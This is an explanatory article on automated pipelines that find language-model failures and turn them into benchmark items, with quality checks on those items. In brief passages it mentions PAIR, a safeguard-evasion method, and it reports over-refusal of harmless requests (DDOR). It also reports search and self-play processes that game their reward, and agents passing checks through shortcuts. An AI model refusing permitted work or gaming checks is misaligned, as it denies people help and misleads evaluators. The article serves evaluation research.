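ProbeLLM's broad strategy, Macro, looks for new topics. It groups the existing questions by similarity, picks the most central question from each group, and has a question-writing model produce a question on a different topic. The local strategy, Micro, changes a detail of one question, such as a name or an attribute, to see whether the tested model fails again. Under both strategies, the question writer can search the web and run Python code to establish the reference answer. ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer.

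The method for dividing the budget is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs also use. Every question is a point in a tree, and the questions derived from it are its branches. For each branch the software records N, the number of new questions it has tried there, and E, the number that the target model failed. The estimated failure rate is p = E/N, or zero for a branch not yet tried. The software then chooses the branch with the highest value of

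p + β √(ln N(parent) / N(child))

The first term favors branches that have produced many failures. The second, weighted by β, favors branches that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the search has visited the parent 20 times. One branch has produced 6 failures in 10 tries, so its score is 0.6 + 0.5 × √(3.00/10), or 0.87. Another has produced 1 failure in 2 tries, so its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × √(3.00/2), or 1.11. The search tries the second branch next because it is less explored, even though its failure rate is lower. If the target model answers correctly, the second branch's score drops to 0.84 while the first's rises slightly to 0.88, and the search returns to the first branch. The same rule decides between Macro and Micro at the top of the tree.

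When the budget runs out, GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failure case. The software groups the cases using both the question and this description, because the target model can fail questions on one subject for unrelated reasons. A model then names the failure mode in each group. It receives a few typical failures, along with failures at the edge of the group, each paired with a similar question that the target model got right. These pairs help it avoid describing the weakness too broadly.

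One of the resulting failure modes concerns database design. The target model correctly creates a separate table for authors but leaves an author column in the books table, which brings back the duplication that the separate table was supposed to remove.

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 search steps from each of five existing benchmarks. The error rates on the generated questions ranged from 31% to 90%. These rates measure how productive the search was, and are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use. In a separate comparison of model generations, GPT-3.5 failed 75% of the questions and GPT-5.2 failed 29%.

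The comparison with earlier methods used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, as the target:

| Method | Error rate across five benchmarks | Failures that fit no group |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | 71–90% | 37% |
| AutoDetect | 38–67% | 61% |
| PAIR | 35–46% | 77% |

AutoDetect derives topics from a model's failures and writes harder questions about them. PAIR was designed for a different purpose, getting past a model's safeguards, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. ProbeLLM clearly outperforms AutoDetect, but over a third of the failures it found did not belong to any failure mode, including half of those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

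Five annotators (four doctoral students and an undergraduate in computer science) checked a sample of the questions. They found that about 94% were answerable, 96% were unambiguous and 94% had a correct reference answer. They also agreed with every judge-model verdict they reviewed. These are good results, but the paper does not give the sample size. If 6% of the questions put to GPT-5.2 had wrong reference answers, those questions could account for about a fifth of its failures.

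Huang and colleagues repeated the search with other models writing the questions. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. The other three target models also failed more of Llama's questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the method works with different writers. But Llama is the weaker model, so one would expect its questions to be no harder than Claude's. A plausible explanation is that more of Llama's reference answers were wrong. Separate human evaluation results for each writer would settle the question, but the researchers do not give them.

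### Guessing the weak skill first

ProbeLLM names failure modes at the end of its search. In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) instead guess the failure modes first and then write problems to test those guesses. They started with MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems on which the target model, Llama 3.3 70B, scores 77%. They ran the model five times on each problem and kept the problems it got wrong every time, which removes most failures due to chance.

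Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then proposed explanations in plain language, such as that the target struggles with modular arithmetic and divisibility. A tool called Hypogenic scored each hypothesis by how much of the data it fitted. To see how specific a hypothesis should be, Fu and colleagues gave the model lists of skills at several levels of detail. For each list they took the two best hypotheses and tested the target model on 20 new problems per hypothesis. The table shows how many it solved:

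| List of skills | Best hypothesis | Second-best hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Very broad | 70% | 90% |
| Broad | 45% | 60% |
| Medium | 90% | 95% |
| Detailed | 55% | 95% |
| Taken from earlier research | 90% | 95% |

In all five rows, the best hypothesis led to harder problems than the second-best one, though in two of them the difference is a single problem. Six of the ten sets turned out easier than MATH itself. The 45% result, for modular arithmetic and divisibility, is nine of 20 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66%. The model is probably worse at these problems than at MATH as a whole, but it is hard to say by how much.

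A correct prediction also does not prove that the hypothesis names the right cause. Fu and colleagues point out that a model may fail modular arithmetic problems because of their wording or the length of their solutions. One way to test the wording explanation would be to rewrite the problems in simpler language and see whether the model still fails them.

Llama both wrote and answered the new problems, and it wrote more flawed ones when the hypothesis was accurate, which makes sense because a model that is bad at modular arithmetic will also be bad at writing problems about it. The researchers removed invalid and ambiguous problems, obtained answers from three stronger models and checked the answers by hand. Without those steps, the most accurate hypotheses would have produced the least reliable items, so builders should expect to check those items the most.

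### How a search goes wrong

A search rewarded only for finding failures will find them in the easiest way, which is often to repeat itself. The model that Perez and colleagues trained, for example, put the word "invisible" in most of its questions. *AIChilles* (2026) describes the same problem in an agent that looks for weaknesses in software. After finding an input that crashed the program, the agent kept proposing similar crashes and missed inputs that made the program slow or its results poor. Assigning a separate agent to each type of weakness solved this, and together the agents covered three types, up from one.

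Repetition can be hard to spot because different questions can test the same skill. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyzes what happens when one model sets tasks to challenge another. If the second model has trouble with long multiplication, the first can keep producing new, difficult questions by adding digits.

One remedy, which Huang and colleagues suggest, is to cap how many failures of each mode count toward a search's score. With a cap of 5, 40 failures in one mode score 5, while five failures in each of eight modes score 40. ProbeLLM does not optimize this score directly, but a benchmark builder could use the score to compare two searches.

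*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compares methods by sorting the failures from all of them into one set of groups, then drawing the same number of failures from each method. It measures how many groups each sample reaches and how evenly it covers them. The samples have to be the same size because a method that finds more failures would otherwise reach more groups by chance.

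A search can also drift into trivia. The late Permian extinction passed AutoBencher's salience test because its Wikipedia article has 1.6 million views. But one of the questions on it is about the ratio of carbon isotopes in buried organic matter, with the expected answer "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". Few people need to get this figure from a model, and the question is so garbled that an expert might have to guess what it means. Mechanical Turk workers rated AutoBencher's questions roughly as important as those in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, though they gave a few the lowest rating.

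The risk grows as models improve, because their remaining gaps are more obscure. One of the last groups of failures that ProbeLLM found in GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialized form of spectroscopy. These failures might interest a chemist, but a builder has to decide whether they belong in a general benchmark.

The surest way to make a model fail is to give it an impossible task. The self-play analysis gives an extreme example from programming, a test that passes or fails at random whatever the code does. The model setting the task can control the difficulty exactly by choosing the probability of passing, and greater skill won't improve the other model's score. A benchmark is more likely to contain milder cases, such as a question with a missing condition.

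Requiring each problem to be solvable helps only partly. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write theorems and another to prove them, and used software to check the proofs. The first model got no reward for a theorem that the second never proved. It still learned to write long, artificial statements, and eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions that were alternatives joined by "or".

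The researchers prevented this by having another model score each theorem for relevance and clarity. They wrote its instructions after reading many generated theorems and noting their flaws. They were generating theorems for training, but a benchmark builder can do the same during a trial run, when changing one prompt may prevent hundreds of bad items.

The questions that a target model never answers correctly may be the most valuable ones in a challenge set, so a builder cannot discard them all. *Search Self-play* (2025) uses a more suitable filter, which gives a model the source documents and keeps a question only if the model then produces the expected answer. This removes questions that the documents cannot answer and keeps those that are hard to answer from memory. The filter would not catch a mistake in the documents, and it is of little use for the anxious patient in MedMistake, because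 no document gives the reply a good doctor would make.

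## Turning a failure into a test item that reproduces it

A failure search produces records of one model making a mistake once. Such a record is not yet a test item, because the mistake may depend on a long conversation or may have happened by chance, in which case the same model might answer correctly on the next try. The record also often lacks the correct answer.

Chance is the easiest problem to deal with, because the builder can rerun the unchanged input a few times before rewriting anything. Making up for a missing answer takes more work. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 490 conversations with a simulated user, replaces the single right answer with two lists. In one conversation, a bakery owner with two part-time employees and about $8,000 in monthly revenue plans a small partnership with a coffee shop. Over several messages the owner adds daily 6 a.m. deliveries,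 a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes, then asks for a rollout plan. The first list gives what a reply must include, here a warning that the bakery lacks the staff and money for the plan. The second gives what a reply must not do, such as offer a timeline without mentioning this shortage. Annotators reviewed 100 of the conversations and found the lists valid in 89.

### How much of the conversation to keep

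The simplest rewrite puts everything into one message, as MedMistake does. To test how this affects failures, Chen and colleagues took 320 cases in which one of four models consistently failed a conversation. They moved the user's facts, constraints and final request into a single prompt and ran the same model again. Half of the failures became consistent passes. As a control, they did the same with conversations the models had consistently passed.

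| What the conversation tests | Failures that became passes | Passes that stayed passes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of corrected and withdrawn constraints | 81% | 91% |
| Combining constraints given at different times | 78% | 92% |
| Putting a firm rule above a preference | 55% | 73% |
| Noticing that a plan has outgrown the user's means | 34% | 55% |
| Going back to an unsettled decision before planning the details | 2% | 14% |

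In the first two rows, the models could usually do the task once they saw all the information together, so a single-message item would not reproduce most of these mistakes. The last row is harder to interpret because almost every case that originally failed also failed as a single prompt, but so did 19 of the 22 that originally passed. The single prompt may therefore be difficult for a separate reason.

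Keeping the whole transcript causes the opposite problem, because the next model has to continue from the first model's replies. Chen and colleagues took models that had passed in their own conversations and had them write only the final reply in a conversation that another model had failed, and 60% of them failed. Even when the researchers reused only the user's messages, 54% failed. Models given their own earlier conversations almost never changed between pass and fail. A benchmark made of frozen transcripts would therefore make held-out models look worse than they are. TurnFlow avoids this with a simulated user who reacts to each model, but then no two models have the same conversation.

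A builder who can tell which turns matter can also cut the transcript down to those. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who wants to leave "not before 6 p.m." The assistant takes this to mean before 6 p.m., and every flight it later suggests is wrong. The traveler's rejection may come several turns later, and it doesn't reveal which earlier answer the assistant misread. An item that kept only the last few messages would leave out the misreading that caused the failure.

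The Loci method considers each flight the traveler might want and identifies which of the assistant's recorded constraints would have excluded it. It treats a constraint that excludes many plausible flights as the most likely to have been misread. In controlled tests with the highest error rate, Loci ranked a misread constraint first in 74.4% of failed conversations, against 62.8% for the best alternative. Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, which exists for flights but not for most medical consultations.

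### Finding the condition that triggers the error

Most pipelines ask a language model to read the failed run and explain what went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared such explanations with reruns. For each of 47 failed runs of a coding agent, they restarted the agent from many points in the run, 331 times on average, and measured how often it then succeeded. A sharp drop in the success rate after one step indicates that the agent went wrong at that step.

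Four judge models read the same runs and named the step where they thought the first mistake occurred. Only 7 of their 188 answers picked the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. For 66% of the steps they named, the chance of success did not fall. A human annotator did not clearly do better, as there was no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

These figures are a smaller problem for a benchmark builder than they seem, because the drop is measured relative to the agent's usual behavior. If the agent makes the same wrong diagnosis almost every time it reaches a certain point, its chance of success is already low before that step and hardly changes afterwards. A judge may therefore be right about a step where the chance of success doesn't drop, and a challenge set needs habitual errors like these. But the judge's explanation is still a guess, and the builder has to test it.

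For a short input, the builder can find the trigger with delta debugging, a software-testing technique that deletes parts of an input and keeps each deletion that leaves the program still failing. *DDOR* (2026) applies it to models that refuse harmless requests. One model refused to help write a misleading email for a security training exercise, and the smallest part that still caused a refusal was "create misleading". A builder can then put these words into other harmless requests.

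A shortened input may fail for a different reason than the original. *SEDCoT* (2026), which uses delta debugging to repair machine-translated COBOL programs, warns that this can happen when the test distinguishes only between pass and fail. For example, an input cut to "ab" may still crash the program, but because of another bug. After each cut, the builder needs to check that the same error occurred.

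### Recognizing the mistake without giving it away

The replication test needs a criterion, set in advance, for what counts as the same error. The criterion should exclude other kinds of bad replies but include replies that make the same error in different words. In the ibuprofen case, the criterion could be that the reply proposes an SSRI without warning about bleeding, which would exclude replies that propose therapy alone.

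The patient's message also has to mention every relevant fact without indicating which one is important. "Can I take sertraline with ibuprofen?" asks directly about the two drugs, so a model that knows about the interaction but tends to overlook a drug in a list would pass. A message that leaves out the ibuprofen wouldn't work either, because no model could be expected to give the warning.

Language models find this balance difficult. In *AutoDataBench*, the test of task-writing agents from the first section, a review of all the agents' working records found that each of the five agents had at some point added a condition to make a task harder and then, to be fair to the solver, spelled it out in the instructions, which made the task easy again. They also treated gaps in the original instructions as defects and filled them, even though the hard part had been working out what to do.

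### ProbeAgent: testing an explanation on new tasks

Reproducing the error once doesn't show that the explanation is right, because the rewritten item may have kept another feature that was the real cause. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) address this in *ProbeAgent* by writing several new tasks that share only the suspected trigger. Their system is a successor to ProbeLLM for agents. An agent here is a language model plus its harness, the software that manages its context, runs its actions and decides when it stops.

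ProbeAgent starts from a benchmark task that the agent fails and has GPT-5.6 Sol build a new version of it. The new version includes a working environment, instructions, a program that checks the result, and a reference solution, and it must pass a series of checks before the agent sees it. If the agent then fails, GPT-5.6 Sol reads the run and writes a four-part explanation of what the agent did or left out, at what point, under what condition, and what it should have done.

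Suppose an agent has to analyze a CSV file and deliver a report, but it stops after computing the right total, without saving anything. The explanation is that the task required a file and the agent didn't write one after the computation, as it should have. ProbeAgent then builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected condition but change the subject, data, tools or output format. One sibling might ask for a database query with the result saved as JSON. The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and a judge model decides whether the same error has recurred. Another omitted save counts, but a wrong total or a failed attempt to save does not.

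A sibling counts as a recurrence if the error appears in any of the attempts, and the verdict depends on the share of siblings in which it recurs:

- *Agent behavior*: at least three siblings tested, and the error recurs in two-thirds or more.
- *Task-specific*: at least three tested, and it recurs in none.
- *Weak*: at least three tested, and it recurs in some but fewer than two-thirds.
- *Unverified*: fewer than three tested.

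Suppose the agent forgets to save in one of its three attempts at the database task, in all three attempts at a spreadsheet task, and in none of its attempts at a third task. The error has recurred in two of the three siblings, so it counts as agent behavior. If the agent had always saved its work in the database task, the error would have recurred in only one of the three, which is a weak result.

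Under this rule, even an occasional error can count as "agent behavior". If an agent forgets to save in 30% of its attempts, it has a 66% chance of forgetting at least once in three attempts, and a 73% chance of doing so on at least two of three siblings. The label therefore means that the error appears in different settings, not necessarily that the agent usually makes it. A builder who wants items that a model fails reliably also needs to count how many attempts fail.

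Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached sibling testing within the budget:

| Result | Explanations | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 | 40.3% |
| Weak | 26 | 21.8% |
| Agent behavior | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations that received a verdict counted as agent behavior, and for about half, the mistake did not recur at all. Some of those explanations were probably wrong. Others may have correctly described an error specific to one task, or the siblings may no longer have contained the trigger. A builder who had turned all 94 explanations into items without testing them would have had many items that did not reproduce the intended mistake.

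Huang and colleagues ran the system on 22 combinations of model and harness, starting from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks. They collected 1,244 explained failures and produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. In one failure mode, the agent keeps planning a required call instead of making it, and the run ends with nothing created. In another, it transfers a customer to a human and omits the closing steps that should follow.

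To check the descriptions, two annotators looked at 30 failures that the system had not used when writing them. Each failure appeared once with the description the system assigned it and once with a similar description from another group. The annotators accepted 28 and 26 of the assigned descriptions (90.0% on average), and each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives (83.3%). The descriptions are therefore specific enough that a person can usually tell the assigned description from a similar one. But the annotators judged only whether a description fitted the run, not whether it named the cause of the failure.

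### Grouping by cause rather than topic

A search that finds the same weakness 40 times would fill the benchmark with 40 versions of one item. Removing exact repeats does little to prevent this, as MedMistake's many questions on suicide risk show. Short labels don't help much either, since Huang and colleagues found that "inconsistent timing artifact" and "invalid timing artifact" could refer to the same failure. A builder needs to group the failures by cause and take a few items from each group.

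Grouping failures by topic would separate an agent that forgets to save a CSV file from one that forgets to save a database result, although both make the same mistake. Grouping by outcome puts different mistakes together. When Huang and colleagues sorted 961 failures into eight fixed categories, the "incomplete" category contained 264 failures that ProbeAgent had divided among 163 groups.

ProbeAgent instead compares the explanations. It combines each failure's summary, cause, correction, trigger and stage into one text, then converts the text into a list of numbers that can be compared with other lists. The texts look alike because they all describe agents failing, so ProbeAgent first subtracts the average of all the lists from each one. It then links very similar pairs, leaves very dissimilar pairs apart, and has a language model decide many of the cases in between.

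Linking similar pairs of runs can still produce bad groups. For example, an agent might never save its report in one run, save an empty file in a second, try to save without permission in a third, and lack permission to read the input in a fourth. Each run resembles the next, so the links put all four in one group, even though the first and last are unrelated and need different corrections.

To break such chains, ProbeAgent requires each group to satisfy

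d(in) − d(out) ≥ μ

where d(in) is the average similarity between all pairs in the group and d(out) is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside it. If a group does not meet the condition, the software removes its weakest links until it splits, and tests the parts again. Without this step, the 961 failures formed 23 groups instead of 505, and one of them contained 650 failures. The share of new failures that a judge model confirmed as belonging to their assigned group fell from 91.8% to 78.0%.

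The condition is strict because it compares an average inside the group with a maximum outside it. Even at the lenient setting used for the main results, 361 of the 565 groups contain a single failure, and only 161 groups have any connection to a sibling test. Many of the 536 descriptions are therefore careful accounts of one mistake, and more failures would be needed to show that they describe failure modes. A builder could treat them as a list of suspected weaknesses and write sibling tests for the most important ones.

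Once a failure mode is established, the builder doesn't have to reuse the original conversations. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), reviewers read failed conversations from a working product, with sensitive details removed, and grouped the causes of failure into six mechanisms. The benchmark uses new conversations that target these mechanisms, which also avoids publishing what real users wrote.

### Loops that make items harder

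If a rewritten item turns out to be too easy, many pipelines send it back for a harder version. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes ATAD, which divides this loop between three models. The *teacher* writes a problem, the *orchestrator* checks that it is clear and solvable, and the *student* tries to solve it. If the student fails, the problem goes into the benchmark. If it succeeds, the orchestrator reads the student's explanation and suggests how the teacher could make the problem harder.

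In most of the problems, the student has to find the part of a text that doesn't belong. An easy one has four sentences about cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) and one about photosynthesis, which the student spots immediately. In the harder version, the odd sentence is about social conformity, which is also a psychology topic but not the paragraph's subject. If the teacher can't produce a valid harder version after several tries, the last valid problem goes into the benchmark, even though the student has usually solved it.

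Yoa and colleagues built four sets of 700 problems, using a different 2024 model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for all three roles in each set. They then tested twelve models on the first and final versions. Accuracy fell on every set, by an average of about 28 percentage points according to the paper's results table, although the text gives 37.3.

The loop was less successful at capturing failures. When GPT-4o was the student, it still solved 72% of the final problems, and the other three models solved between 44% and 63% of theirs. Some of these problems must have been included without a failure, and in others the failure did not recur. For GPT-4o's problems that went through all four difficulty levels, the first rewrite lowered the tested models' average accuracy only from 83.9% to 83.3%. Most of the drop came in the last rewrite, which lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 70.9%.

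Defects in the problems can also account for part of their difficulty. When the researchers removed the orchestrator, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by another four points, but GPT-4o, acting as a reviewer, approved only 38% of the problems, compared with 87% when the orchestrator had checked them. No humans reviewed the problems in this comparison, and the orchestrator's instructions for harder versions tell it to be lenient about minor imperfections.

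*AutoDataBench* is more demanding because each new task must be harder or easier by the right amount and also target a weakness seen in the target model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 24 existing tasks six times each, and another model listed the recurring errors and risky decisions in its attempts. An agent then had 45 minutes to write a new task without seeing the list. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to solve the new task in one to four of six attempts. Requiring at least one success suits training data, but a challenge set would not need it.

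In one original task, the solver had to find a customer's email and post a summary, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in all six attempts. The agent based on Kimi K3 replaced it with a task about a mailbox of overnight alerts. The solver has to report every critical incident still open at 7 a.m., and some later emails close incidents that earlier ones opened. It therefore has to decide which of two conflicting sources is valid, which is one of the points on the hidden list. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the new task in two of six attempts.

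Such successes were rare. Depending on the agent, between 14.6% and 25.0% of the new tasks fell within the difficulty range. Among the in-range tasks with no disqualifying defect, the average score for covering the listed behaviors was between 0.70 and 0.97 out of 1. The agents could target a weakness but had trouble judging how hard the new task would be. Staying close to the original task helped with difficulty but could produce near-copies. The agent that landed in the range most often had 7 of its 12 in-range tasks disqualified, typically because they were the original with new names and numbers.

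The agents could have measured difficulty by running the target model on their drafts, but they often left this to the last minutes, or tested once, made a large change and submitted the new version without retesting it. With 180 minutes instead of 45, Kimi K3's overall score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The longer run also used a higher reasoning setting, so the extra time may not account for the whole gain.

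### How a rewrite goes wrong

A rewrite can leave out a fact that the solver needs. In 220 of ProbeAgent's 1,451 rounds of task building, a model reviewer found that the instructions omitted a necessary rule. In 51 rounds, the environment revealed the solution. The reviewer found these faults by comparing the instructions with the program that checks the result. The equivalent for the ibuprofen item is to check that the patient's message supports each part of the reference answer.

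A rewrite can also test a different skill from the original. In one of ProbeAgent's trials, a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines became an unrelated code-editing task. The new task could still have had a working solution and a matching checker, so only a comparison with the original would expose the change. In ATAD, the orchestrator rejected a paragraph in which no sentence was clearly out of place. The teacher's replacement contained the false claim that the philosopher Albert Camus based his idea of the absurd on quantum mechanics. This made the answer clearer, and Yoa and colleagues present it as an improvement, but a solver can now find the answer by knowing a fact about Camus, without following how the sentences fit together. The agents in *AutoDataBench* similarly made tasks harder by adding steps and tightening tolerances, instead of making the decision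 itself harder.

Turning a failure into a test item can also remove what triggered it, so the model that made the mistake now passes. This is hard to notice by reading the new item. In *AutoDataBench*, the weakness an agent said it was targeting was often absent from the target model's attempts, while the task exposed other weaknesses the agent had not intended. The builder therefore has to run the original model on the new item and read what it did.

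The replication test catches a lost trigger, but it favors items with the other two faults. A model will fail a question with a missing fact, and it may well fail one that tests a different and harder skill. Unless the judge is strict about what counts as the same mistake, both will pass as successful reproductions. The control that Chen and colleagues used helps here. It applies the same rewriting to some cases that the model handled correctly. If many of them turn into failures, the rewriting is adding difficulty.

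## Checking items by machine before anyone reads them

Keeping only the items that a model fails can raise the share of defective ones from 5% to about a third, as the first section showed. Bayes' rule gives the share for any model and any set of candidates. Let π be the share of candidates that are defective, *a* the probability that the model fails a defective item, and *b* the probability that it fails a sound one. Then

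P(defective | failed) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

As an illustration, if π is 5%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, the model fails 45 defective items and 95 sound ones out of 1,000 candidates. The pipeline keeps these 140 items, of which 32% are defective. On the same candidates, a better model that fails only 2% of the sound items would fail 19 of them and the same 45 defective ones, raising the defective share to 70%.

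Selecting for failure multiplies the odds that an item is defective by *a/b*, which is 9 in the first case and 45 in the second. To return the defect rate to its original 5%, a check that discarded no sound items would have to remove 8 of every 9 defective items in the first case and 44 of every 45 in the second.

Rerunning items to rule out chance failures raises the share of defective items further. If half of the 95 sound items pass on a second run and are dropped, while the 45 defective ones fail again, nearly half of the remaining items are defective. The reruns are still worth doing, but the builder also needs checks of the items themselves.

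### Running the item

In the strongest checks, software determines the result. A proof checker can verify that a theorem follows from its premises, and a short program can try every time slot in a scheduling question to see whether a solution exists. Neither check shows that the formal version of a question means the same as the original wording.

Even a grader that only compares a model's answer with a reference answer can make mistakes. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark whose grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the reference answer was "$5". A grader can also accept wrong answers. If it allows any number within 0.01% of the reference answer, it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, though it would reject 11 when the answer is 10. A builder can find such faults by testing the grader on a few correct answers in different formats and a few answers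 that are slightly wrong.

Tasks for agents usually come with a program that checks the result. Huang and colleagues, who built ProbeAgent, surveyed 45,811 benchmark tasks and found that 88.1% could be graded by running code. The tasks that needed a judge model were concentrated in benchmarks with simulated users, which is also where MedMistake gets its failures.

When a task has such a program, the builder can test it with *control runs*, attempts whose correct verdict is known in advance. ProbeAgent uses two. The reference solution must pass, which shows that the checking program accepts at least one solution. An agent that does nothing must fail, which shows that the program doesn't accept everything. These runs are part of a rule for admitting a new task:

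Λ = λ(exec) × λ(read) × λ(review)

Each factor is 1 if the task passes that check and 0 if it doesn't, so one failed check excludes the task. The first factor covers the control runs. The second requires the checking program's source code to be available, with no tests hidden elsewhere. For the third, a separate agent reads the instructions and code to look for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.

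### Looking up or computing the answer

A builder can't check a factual question by running it, but a model can look up the answer in a document or compute it with code. AutoBencher and ProbeLLM do this while writing the question. DataGen, a data-generation system that Huang and colleagues cite, uses code to check labels and retrieved documents to check facts.

A second check is most useful if it starts from the question alone. For example, a model can write its own program from the wording of a mathematics problem. If the result differs from the reference answer, either this program or the one that produced the reference answer is wrong, or the wording allows two readings. Any of these is a good reason to hold the item back. If the results match, the answer is probably right, though both programs may be based on the same misreading of the question.

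This check is weaker than running a solution, because a retrieved page can be out of date or answer a slightly different question. As with SEA's answers from Wikipedia, a match also doesn't show that the question has only one correct option.

### What a reviewing agent finds

ProbeAgent's reviewer can read a task but cannot run or repair it, and it has to justify its verdict using the instructions and the checking program. If the reviewer rejects the task, the model that built it can try again, for up to five rounds or 30 minutes.

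Over 1,451 rounds, the control runs rejected 349 candidates. The reviewer rejected another 638, well over half of those that had passed the control runs. Besides the missing rules and leaked solutions described in the previous section, it found the following faults, sometimes several in one round:

| Fault | Rounds | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut earns a pass without the intended work | 565 | Models pass without the skill |
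| The program does not check the requested outcome | 323 | Models pass with wrong or incomplete work |
| The program enforces a requirement that the instructions do not state | 255 | Models fail with valid work |
| Nobody could follow the instructions as written | 92 | Every model fails |

The control runs miss shortcuts because neither includes one. Suppose an agent has to analyze some data and save a report, and the program only checks that a file called "report" exists. The reference solution passes and the idle agent fails, as they should, but an agent that saves an empty file also passes. A third control run with an empty report would expose this, and a fourth could submit a plausible report with the wrong total, but each extra run catches only the shortcut that somebody thought of.

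Selecting for failure removes an item with a shortcut if the target model takes the shortcut and passes. If the target model misses the shortcut and fails, the item stays, and a held-out model that later finds the shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. The calculation at the start of this section therefore applies mainly to defects that cause correct work to be marked wrong.

Some defects also got past all three checks. Huang and colleagues manually audited 20 randomly chosen environments and found one with a wrong expected value. If ambiguous output formats also count as defects, 6 of the 20 were defective. In some, the program required a particular spacing or order of fields that the instructions did not mention. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

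The wrong expected value shows that a reference solution can fail to expose errors in the program that checks it. The solution had to pass, so it must have produced the same wrong value. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the solution and the program, and also served as the reviewer in a separate session. Using another company's model for the review at least avoids relying on a model to catch its own errors.

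The control runs are more informative when every agent fails a task. The researchers reran the reference solutions for nine such tasks, and all nine passed. This rules out a broken environment, otherwise the obvious explanation for the failures, but it doesn't rule out an unstated rule, because a reference solution that relies on one would still pass.

### Filtering 16,669 generated questions

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied what automatic checks remove on a larger scale by having language models design whole benchmarks. They summarized four existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. In most settings, six models wrote questions from these summaries and ten answered them.

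Software first checked that each question had the required format. A judge model then read questions along with their reference answers and a few of the models' replies, and flagged those that were ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly answered. Of the 16,669 questions, 14,893 survived, so the filter removed 10.7%. The rate was much higher for some kinds of question than for others:

| Kind of question | Written | Removed |
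|---|---|---|
| Easiest of five intended levels | 2,272 | 4.3% |
| Hardest of five intended levels | 1,554 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary | 12,620 | 8.1% |
| Written to exploit a weakness | 4,038 | 18.5% |
| Multiple choice with one correct option | 10,324 | 6.0% |
| Answer in a set structure, such as a table | 1,439 | 24.0% |

The filter therefore had the highest removal rate for the questions most like those in a challenge set. Some of these removals may have been overcautious, because the judge model sees other models' replies and might mistake a hard question for a defective one when those replies disagree with the reference answer. The filter also drops questions that nobody can score reliably, which partly explains the high removal rate for questions with structured answers.

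The share of questions removed also varied with their language. The filter removed 6.4% of Llama 4 Maverick's computer science questions in English and 23.9% in Chinese, so a survival rate measured in one language may not hold in another.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the surviving questions separated strong models from weak ones, by correlating success on each question with success on the others. A question with a wrong reference answer usually scores low on this measure, because models that know the subject are marked wrong. Designers with more questions removed produced sets that separated the models less well; the correlation between removals and separation was about −0.62.

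That correlation is based on six designer models. GPT-5 mini had the fewest questions removed (3.5%) and the best separation, and without it the correlation in the published averages falls to about −0.15. Zheng and colleagues suggest that many sets are hard only because they are ambiguous or inconsistent, which is plausible, but six models are too few to establish it.

### Why 97.3% agreement can be poor agreement

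Two people then audited a sample of 150 questions and marked each one that had a fatal flaw. Both rated 146 of the questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five of those, or 3.4%. They agreed on 97.3% of the 146. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.32.

The low alpha follows from how rare the flaws were. Agreement on 97.3% of 146 questions means that the raters disagreed on four. Since five questions had at least one mark, both raters must have marked the same question only once. Together they made 6 marks in 292 ratings. If those 6 marks had fallen at random, the raters would have disagreed on about 4.0% of the questions, and they actually disagreed on 2.7%. Alpha compares the two:

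α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.0274 / 0.0404 = 0.32

The 97.3% agreement mostly reflects the 141 questions that neither person marked as flawed. Two people who marked almost nothing would agree on nearly every question, even without reading any. These two seldom agreed on which questions were flawed. On a five-point scale for ambiguity, alpha was −0.88, which means that their ratings differed systematically.

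This makes the 3.4% hard to use as a defect rate. It would be 0.7% if a flaw counted only when both reviewers saw it, and the sample deliberately covered questions of different apparent quality. The audit also can't show whether the automatic filter was too strict or too lenient. To find out, a builder should have people review some of the rejected questions separately from the accepted ones, and discuss every question they disagree on.

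### Using the models' answers to find suspect items

Reviewers can also use the pattern of models' right and wrong answers to find the items most worth reading. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a method that flags questions whose statistics fall outside the range expected if a model's average score summarized its ability. If strong models miss a question that weak ones get right, for example, the reference answer may be wrong. An expert then reviews the flagged questions.

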